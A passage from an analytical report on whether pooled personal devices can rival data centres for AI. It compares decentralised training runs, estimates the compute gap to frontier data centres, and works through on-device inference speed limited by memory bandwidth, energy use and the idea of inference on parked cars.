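However, reinforcement learning starts from a model already trained on large amounts of text. If that training can happen only in data centres, pools still depend on whoever publishes the resulting models.

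### The runs so far

The table shows the main runs that trained a model from scratch. Pluralis measured the compute figure for Pluralis-8B. The other compute figures come from the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters (billions) | Training compute (FLOP) | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s |
| Node0-7.5B, 2025 | 7.5 | 1.6 × 10^21 | Over 1,700 consumer cards |
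| Consilience 40B, 2025 | 40 | 2.9 × 10^23 | Nodes on a network that links data centres |
| Covenant-72B, 2025–26 | 72 | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B, May–June 2026 | 8.6 | 3.1 × 10^22 | About 60 outside machines at a time, mostly gaming and workstation cards, plus Pluralis's own |
| Orion-100B, 2026 | 100 | 6.6 × 10^20 | 48 A100s in five data centres |
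| Pluralis-13B, September 2026 | 13 | 4.9 × 10^21 | A mix of home and rented machines |

INTELLECT-1 and Consilience 40B accepted only approved participants, while anyone with suitable hardware could join Covenant-72B. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) compared the three models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% and Covenant-72B scored 67.1%. Consilience 40B, built by the start-up Nous Research, scored 24.2%, no better than guessing, although it was trained with almost five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1.

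Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023, scored 65.6% on the same test after training on nearly twice as much text as Covenant-72B. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in data and training methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training over the internet, but it does show that a pool can produce a competent model of this size.

At least 70 participants took part over the whole Covenant-72B run, using chips far beyond what people have at home. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz says that renting eight B200s costs about $50 an hour and objects that almost nobody can join a network that requires them.

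The connections probably also had to be fast. Lidin and colleagues report only 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of computing, with downloads limited to 500 megabits per second. But each participant downloaded up to 19 compressed updates of about 16 gigabits each, which would take ten minutes at that speed. The limit may have applied to each of a participant's eight chips, since a total of 4 gigabits per second, which few homes have, would reduce the time to about 75 seconds.

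Checking the work also made training less efficient. Before using an update, the network tested whether it improved the model, and whether it improved it more on the participant's assigned text than on other text. The second test catches participants who copy someone else's update. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates each round and the network used updates from 16.9 of them, so about 30% of the work was wasted. Some of this waste was deliberate, because the network kept spare participants to replace any who dropped out.

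Two companies claim larger models. Macrocosmos stopped training its 100-billion-parameter model, Orion-100B, after about two days because of the cost. It had trained the model on only 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of the number used for Covenant-72B, so the run tested the system but did not produce a useful model. The blockchain company 0G Labs (2026) says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 over connections of 1 gigabit per second. Its announcement gives neither the amount of training text nor the type of chips, so the model's size is little guide to how much computing power the company used.

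Cruz presents Orion-100B as evidence that pooled training can be cheaper. A full copy of the model ran on 16 separately rented A100s for about $20 an hour, compared with $50 for eight B200s. However, the B200s have about 3.6 times the nominal 16-bit speed for 2.5 times the price, so the A100s cost more per operation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, concludes that the field still lacks clear cost measurements for geographically scattered machines.

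### How much of this hardware was in people's homes?

The Pluralis runs come closest to training on personal devices. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that 303 participants contributed over 1,700 consumer graphics cards to Node0-7.5B, many of them on connections slower than 100 megabits per second. The run lasted just over three weeks. Dividing its computation by that time gives an average of about 9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, slightly less than the peak speed of a single H100. Most of the cards were probably not connected for the whole run, and exchanges between machines often failed. In some exchanges, a machine combined its changes with only a tenth of its partners.

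Pluralis-8B was much more productive, averaging about 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 40 days. Of the 330 outside machines, 55% had an RTX 4090 or 5090, 23% had workstation cards, and 22% had the L40S, a data-centre card. By the end of the run, the L40S had become the most common card.

Even the gaming cards were often not in gaming computers. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of main memory, while a typical gaming PC has perhaps 32. Pluralis required at least 80 gigabytes of main memory, 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second. The main memory requirement alone would exclude most home computers. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* confirms that its runs combine home computers with machines from cloud companies and rental marketplaces. Counting all 330 as personal devices would therefore be wrong, but the share that were personal devices is unknown.

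Pluralis also supplied much of the hardware. Its machines ran the first and last stages, which had 30% of the pool's nominal computing power. They also ran four copies of each of the five stages in between. If those copies were about as fast as the other copies, Pluralis provided nearly half of the pool's nominal computing power.

Avraham and colleagues report that the pool processed 63% as much text per unit of nominal computing power as a centralised cluster of H100s, even though machines left the network 607 times. They also found that the model learned almost as well as one trained in a single cluster. But the comparison model used the same compression, so the result does not show how much the compression reduced the model's quality. The comparison also covered less than half of the run.

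### Training across one company's data centres

Google DeepMind uses some of the same methods for a different purpose, to train models across distant data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second between data centres. Groups of chips train separately and exchange updates in the background, so a failure in one group does not stop the others. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods over the same distance.

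In simulations with eight data centres, the method reduced the required bandwidth from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. When hardware failed often, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 27% for ordinary training. In real training runs, models trained with the method averaged 64.1% on a set of tests, compared with 64.4% for the conventional method.

This is distributed training between whole data centres, so it adds no personal hardware to a country's usable capacity, though it could let a company use idle or older chips in several places. The required 0.84 gigabits per second is 14 times Epoch AI's figure for home upload speed.

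Companies can also build faster links between sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calls this "decentralized" too, and describes a hypothetical run across 23 sites with a combined power of 10 gigawatts, connected by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. It would let the sites exchange full updates at every step, but no group of home users could afford it.

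### How far behind are the largest pools?

In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the largest active network it had found was Templar, which was training Covenant-72B. It estimated Templar's speed at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 1/300 of the 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s that a frontier data centre could achieve in 8-bit training.

The true gap was probably about ten times larger. Lidin and colleagues' figures for the batch size and the length of each round allow a separate estimate, assuming the maximum of 20 participants:

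20 participants × 192 texts × 2,048 tokens × 30 steps ≈ 236 million tokens per round

236 million tokens ÷ 1,270 s ≈ 186,000 tokens/s

6 × 72 billion parameters × 186,000 tokens/s ≈ 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s

Templar's training run started on 12 September 2025, according to its *checkpoint one*, and the network announced the finished model almost six months later. At Epoch AI's speed, the run would have taken six days. That speed is also more than twice the combined peak 16-bit speed of 160 B200s. Unless many more machines were working on something else, Templar was nearly 4,000 times slower than the frontier site.

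### Will pools catch up?

Epoch AI calculates that the largest decentralised runs grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and 2025, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs grew about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up around the middle of 2031.

Epoch AI expects better methods to overcome the bandwidth problem, but doubts that pools will gather enough hardware to train frontier models. Folding@home's peak speed would be enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, but not a current frontier model. The $30 billion invested in Bitcoin equipment would buy an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, which could train a frontier model of 2025. From these two cases, Epoch AI estimates that the pooled networks of 2025 could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold. The largest companies have little reason to contribute, because they can build more efficient data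 centres of their own.

Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis, is more optimistic. In *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), he argues that a pool could gather far more computing power than any company, since Bitcoin miners already used about 17 gigawatts in 2022. But comparing power use is misleading because Bitcoin machines cost much less per gigawatt than AI hardware. By Epoch AI's figures, the money needed for 17 gigawatts of Bitcoin machines would buy only about one gigawatt of AI hardware. Contributors would have to spend roughly $500 billion to reach 17 gigawatts of AI hardware.

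The runs of 2026 fall short of 20-fold annual growth. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, which came out about 16 months earlier. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, the same as at the frontier, so the gap did not narrow. Covenant-72B used only 1.6 times as much computation as Consilience 40B. A handful of runs is too few to establish a new trend, but a 20-fold increase on Consilience would have meant a run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2026, and every run in the table used less than a tenth of that.

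BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that the network behind Covenant-72B intended to train a trillion-parameter model next. If every parameter were active for each token and the model were trained on as much text as Covenant-72B, the run would take 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which would put decentralised training back on Epoch AI's trend. At the speed calculated above, it would take more than two and a half years. To finish in three months, the network would need about ten times as many chips, or a design that uses only some of the parameters for each token.

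Training runs on gaming and workstation cards have grown faster, from a much lower base. Pluralis-8B came nine months after Node0-7.5B and used 19 times as much computation. It used fewer machines, so the growth came from faster cards, a longer run and better methods. Pluralis admitted about 60 outside machines at a time. It received applications from 612 internet addresses, two-thirds of which were never admitted. Even if all the applicants had joined at once with similar hardware, the pool would have had only a few hundred H100-equivalents, compared with about 300,000 at the largest data centres of 2025.

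A large technology company might recruit many more device owners. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* describes a patent application, published in 2026, for a system that would divide training into small tasks and run them on idle gaming PCs. Owners would have to opt in, and could earn credits for software or possibly money. Microsoft has not announced such a product.

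A successful national pool in the invented country, with 1% of gaming-card owners taking part, averaged 150 H100-equivalents before subtracting losses from reduced speed and checking. If the cards ran at 24% of their peak speed, as the machines in Pluralis-8B did, the pool would do about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 100 days, roughly two-thirds of the computation used to train Covenant-72B. The country's data centres, running at 40% of their peak speed, could do the same amount in a little over four hours.

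## How much AI work can personal devices do on their own?

A personal device can run an AI model for its owner without joining a pool, so slow connections between machines and false registrations do not matter. In 2026 many phones can run models with a few billion parameters. A good gaming card can run models with about 30 billion, which probably match the best models of about a year earlier. Inference is therefore the strongest reason to count personal hardware. However, a device's speed at inference depends mostly on its memory, which FLOP/s does not measure. No reliable figure exists for how much AI use happens on devices.

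### Memory sets the pace

A model has to fit in a device's memory to run at a useful speed. A model with 8 billion parameters in 4-bit format takes up 4 gigabytes, which most laptops and many newer phones can hold.

The device also has to read the model's weights from memory again for every token it writes, because each token depends on the one before. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the resulting limit for one user:

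tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model's weights

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from memory each second. For a laptop with a bandwidth of 100 gigabytes per second and a 4-gigabyte model, the limit is:

100 GB/s ÷ 4 GB = 25 tokens per second

That is faster than most people read. A phone with 77 gigabytes per second could reach about 19.

Real devices come fairly close to the limit. *An MLIR-Based Compilation Method for Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests on a small chip with a bandwidth of 64 gigabytes per second. A 1.67-gigabyte model generated 30 tokens per second, which is 78% of the limit, and a 5.39-gigabyte model generated 9.8, which is 83%.

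Most of the device's arithmetic speed goes unused. According to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), an ordinary processor can do about 20 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, but a 4-bit model needs only 4 per byte. Writing 25 tokens per second with the 8-billion-parameter model takes about 0.4 trillion operations per second, or 1% of the speed of a laptop advertised at 40 trillion.

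Long conversations slow the device down, because the model keeps a cache of data about every earlier token and rereads it to generate each new one. By Patel and Singh's figures, the cache for Meta's Llama 3 8B takes up about 0.5 gigabytes after 4,000 tokens and 17 gigabytes after 128,000. The example laptop's limit would fall from 25 tokens per second to 22 after 4,000 tokens, and to fewer than 5 after 128,000 if the cache fitted in its memory at all.

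A model that does not fit in memory is slower still because, as *LazyWeights* (2026) explains, the device has to fetch part of the weights from storage for every token. Suppose the laptop has 12 gigabytes of free memory and a drive that reads 5 gigabytes per second. With a 20-gigabyte model, it would need 1.6 seconds per token just to fetch the missing 8 gigabytes, whereas with enough memory it could write 5 tokens per second.

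Arithmetic speed still matters for processing the user's prompt, because a chip can process all the prompt's tokens together. Processing an 8,000-token prompt with the 8-billion-parameter model takes about 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP. A processor that runs at 10^12 FLOP/s would need about two minutes before producing the first word, while an H100 at its peak 16-bit speed would need about 0.13 seconds.

### One reading of the weights, many users

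A data-centre chip can read a model's weights once and use them to generate the next token for many users, which is called batching. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, for one type of rack with 72 NVIDIA chips. With 5 requests at a time, the rack generated 804 tokens per second. With 1,536 requests, it generated 48,929, or 61 times as many, although each user's speed fell from 161 tokens per second to 32.

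Batching requests from more users eventually stops helping. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) analyzes a trillion-parameter model whose weights take up 500 gigabytes. With 8,000-token prompts, a rack gains from each additional user up to about 870, where arithmetic speed becomes the limit. With 25,000-token prompts, it reaches that limit at about 130 users.

Because of batching, the number of laptops that equal one H100 depends on how many people share the H100. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes per second. Suppose that it runs the same 4-gigabyte model for 140 people, each with a 4,000-token conversation:

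data to read for each round of tokens: 4 GB + 140 × 0.54 GB ≈ 80 GB

time per round: 80 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s ≈ 0.024 seconds

140 tokens ÷ 0.024 seconds ≈ 5,900 tokens per second

| Basis of comparison | Laptops per H100 |
|---|---|
| Advertised 8-bit operations per second | 50 |
| Tokens per second, one user on each machine | 33 |
| Tokens per second, 140 users on the H100 and one on the laptop | 270 |

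The last two rows use upper limits, and an H100 with one user may fall well short of its limit. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that it reached only 27% of its peak bandwidth in tests, because the server's CPU could not start operations on it fast enough. NVIDIA's much smaller L4 card reached 81%. If the laptop also reached about 80%, an H100 with one user would match only about 11 laptops.

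In *What Does Elon Musk Think About AI on Smartphones?*, Jarich compares phones and data centres by adding up operations per second. Five billion phones with top-end chips would have ten times the capacity of about five million H200s, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. Jarich acknowledges that few phones have such chips and that the two kinds of hardware suit different tasks. Even if every phone had one, their advantage would be smaller for inference. With the 8-billion-parameter model and 4,000-token conversations, the phones could generate about twice as many tokens as fully shared H200s, and only if all five billion were running at once.

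Ignoring memory also distorts comparisons between data-centre chips. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, but it generates tokens up to 1.9 times as fast with a 70-billion-parameter model, according to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*. NVIDIA's newer GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 on Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, but only 2.5 times its 8-bit arithmetic speed.

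However, the index would be a poor way to rate personal devices because it estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has a context of 262,000 tokens. For Llama 3 8B, the cache for one such request would take up about 35 gigabytes, so a laptop with 16 gigabytes would score zero, although it can answer short questions. The scores are also theoretical. In a check with one large model, the GB300 achieved about half its modelled speed, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*.

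Data centres are pulling ahead of personal devices faster on long tasks than in FLOP/s. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that inference capacity for long tasks grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Ways around the limit

Some models use only part of their weights for each token. For these models, the rule uses the size of that part, but the whole model still has to fit in memory. In *The LLM Time Machine*, jhammant contrasts Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, which uses all 27 billion parameters for each token, with rivals that use about 3 billion. In 4-bit format on the example laptop, the Qwen model could generate at most 7 tokens per second, while a model that uses 3 billion parameters could generate about 67.

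This design helps most when a chip serves one user. A data-centre chip serving many people may have to read nearly all the weights anyway, because their tokens use different parts of the model.

Speculative decoding is another way to write more than one token each time the large model is read from memory. A small model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all at once. Epoch AI estimates that the best versions triple writing speed when reading from memory is the bottleneck. A laptop could also gain from this, but it would need enough memory to hold both models.

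### What runs on phones, laptops and gaming cards?

The table gives examples from 2026, all in 4-bit format or similarly compressed. The figures come from two small websites, Intelligibberish (2026) and Neoteric (2026), so they are only a rough guide.

| Hardware | Model | Memory needed | Reported speed (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone or very small computer | Google's Gemma 4 E2B | about 1.5 GB | over 60 |
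| Computer whose processor and graphics share memory | Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 22 GB | not given |
| Gaming card with 24 GB | Google's Gemma 4 31B | about 20 GB | over 30 |

Reading 1.5 gigabytes 60 times a second would take 90 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, more than the phone in Patel and Singh's example has. Most phones probably run slower than the speeds in the table.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models running on a single RTX 5090 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from July 2025 scored 53 on an index of AI ability, against 52 for OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. But GPT-5, released about a week after the Qwen3 model, scored 69. Epoch AI warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular tests.

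Epoch AI's list of its research on open models, *Open-weight models*, included no newer study of consumer cards by late November 2026. It does include later work on open models of any size. These models trailed closed ones by four months on average from January 2026. The gap was 6–7 months in cyber capabilities and about 7 months in a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Models that fit on a single gaming card must trail by at least as much, because the largest open models are too big for one. The weights of a trillion-parameter model in 4-bit format would fill 16 RTX 5090s.

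Published test questions may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. The lag for models that run on a gaming card is therefore probably closer to a year than to six months, and could be longer.

In April 2026, a model that fits on one graphics card was fairly close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at coding. Neoteric reports that the smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6%.

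Phones are further behind. Tunguz, an investor, writes that Gemma 4 E4B, a model small enough to run on a phone, matches GPT-4o, which came out 23 months earlier. The comparison seems to rest on one short programming test, so it is weak evidence of how the two models compare on other tasks.

Progress on gaming cards may also be slower than Epoch AI's study suggests. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, predicts that a model running on one RTX 5090 will match GLM 5.2, a large open model, in roughly 18 months. If large open models are four months behind the frontier, models on the card would be almost two years behind it. Osman runs a company that promotes local AI, so the forecast is unlikely to be deliberately pessimistic.

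### How much AI use runs locally?

There is no reliable figure for the share of AI use that runs on personal devices. Most local use goes unrecorded, and download counts don't measure it, since one person may download a model and never use it while another uses it all day.

Epoch AI cites an estimate that AI providers together process about 5 billion tokens per second, counting only their own traffic. In a hypothetical case where 100 million people each ran a model on a laptop at 25 tokens per second for ten minutes a day, the laptops would average about 17 million tokens per second, or 0.3% of the providers' total. That total probably includes prompt tokens, and if only one token in nine is output, the laptops would produce about 3% as much output as the providers. The same laptops running all day could write 2.5 billion tokens per second, so their capacity is a very poor guide to how much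 they are used.

Token counts also leave out much of what phones do with AI, such as recognising speech and improving photos. Energy use covers these tasks, but the available figures predate the spread of chatbots. In 2021, machine learning used less than 3% of the energy that smartphones consumed, compared with 10–15% in Google's data centres.

### Do phones use less energy than data centres?

Google found that training a tiny model took about 12 times as much energy on phones as in a data centre. The model had about 10,000 parameters and was trained on 10 million examples. Training it used about 47 kilojoules in the data centre and about 567 kilojoules on phones. The phones themselves used only 186 kilojoules, and the servers and internet connections that coordinated them used the rest. The comparison is rough because the data-centre chip was almost idle while it trained such a small model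 and could have been more efficient.

Chargers add to the total. Google found that phone chargers wasted about twice as much energy as the phones used. Most of the 20 watt-hours wasted per phone each day came from chargers left plugged in with no phone attached or with a fully charged phone, which happens whether or not the phone runs AI. Only about 3.6 watt-hours were lost during charging itself, so the overhead for additional AI work is closer to 40% than 200%, compared with about 10% in a cloud data centre.

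For inference, Access Partnership claims that running AI on devices cuts power use by up to 90%. It gives no measurements of its own, and the saving may come largely from using a smaller model. With the same model on both machines, batching can make the data centre more efficient. Suppose the example laptop draws 30 watts while it writes 22 tokens per second, and the H100 accounts for an eighth of a 10-kilowatt server:

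| Machine | Users | Energy per token (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 1 | 1.4 |
| H100 | 1 | 1.7 |
| H100 | 140 | 0.2 |

These figures use the upper limits on speed and leave out cooling and the network. They suggest that a busy data centre uses about a seventh as much energy per token as the laptop, while a nearly idle one uses no less than the laptop.

### Could parked Teslas answer other people's questions?

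Idle private hardware could also run inference for other people. On a Tesla earnings call in 2024, Elon Musk imagined a future fleet of 100 million cars with perhaps a kilowatt of inference hardware each, or 100 gigawatts in total. That would be about eight times the estimated capacity of the EU's data centres in 2025.

This was a thought experiment about a fleet that does not exist. Jarich estimates that about 5 million Teslas were on the road at the end of 2024. Jarich describes no trial of the idea and considers it unclear whether it would work technically or commercially. The computers in today's cars are meant to run the car's own driver assistance.

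The idea avoids the main problem with pooled training, because each car could hold a complete model and answer requests without waiting for other cars. But kilowatts don't measure how much output the cars could produce. If eight million cars each had the example laptop's memory bandwidth and ran its 4-gigabyte model for one user at a time, they could generate at most 200 million tokens per second. With one car in ten available, the maximum would be 20 million, or 0.4% of the traffic that AI providers already handle. Batching requests could raise the figure if the cars had enough spare memory.

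Tesla would also need the owners' agreement and a way to pay them. A car that drew one kilowatt for ten hours overnight would use 10 kilowatt-hours of the owner's electricity. Customers would have to accept that their questions ran on a computer in a stranger's car.
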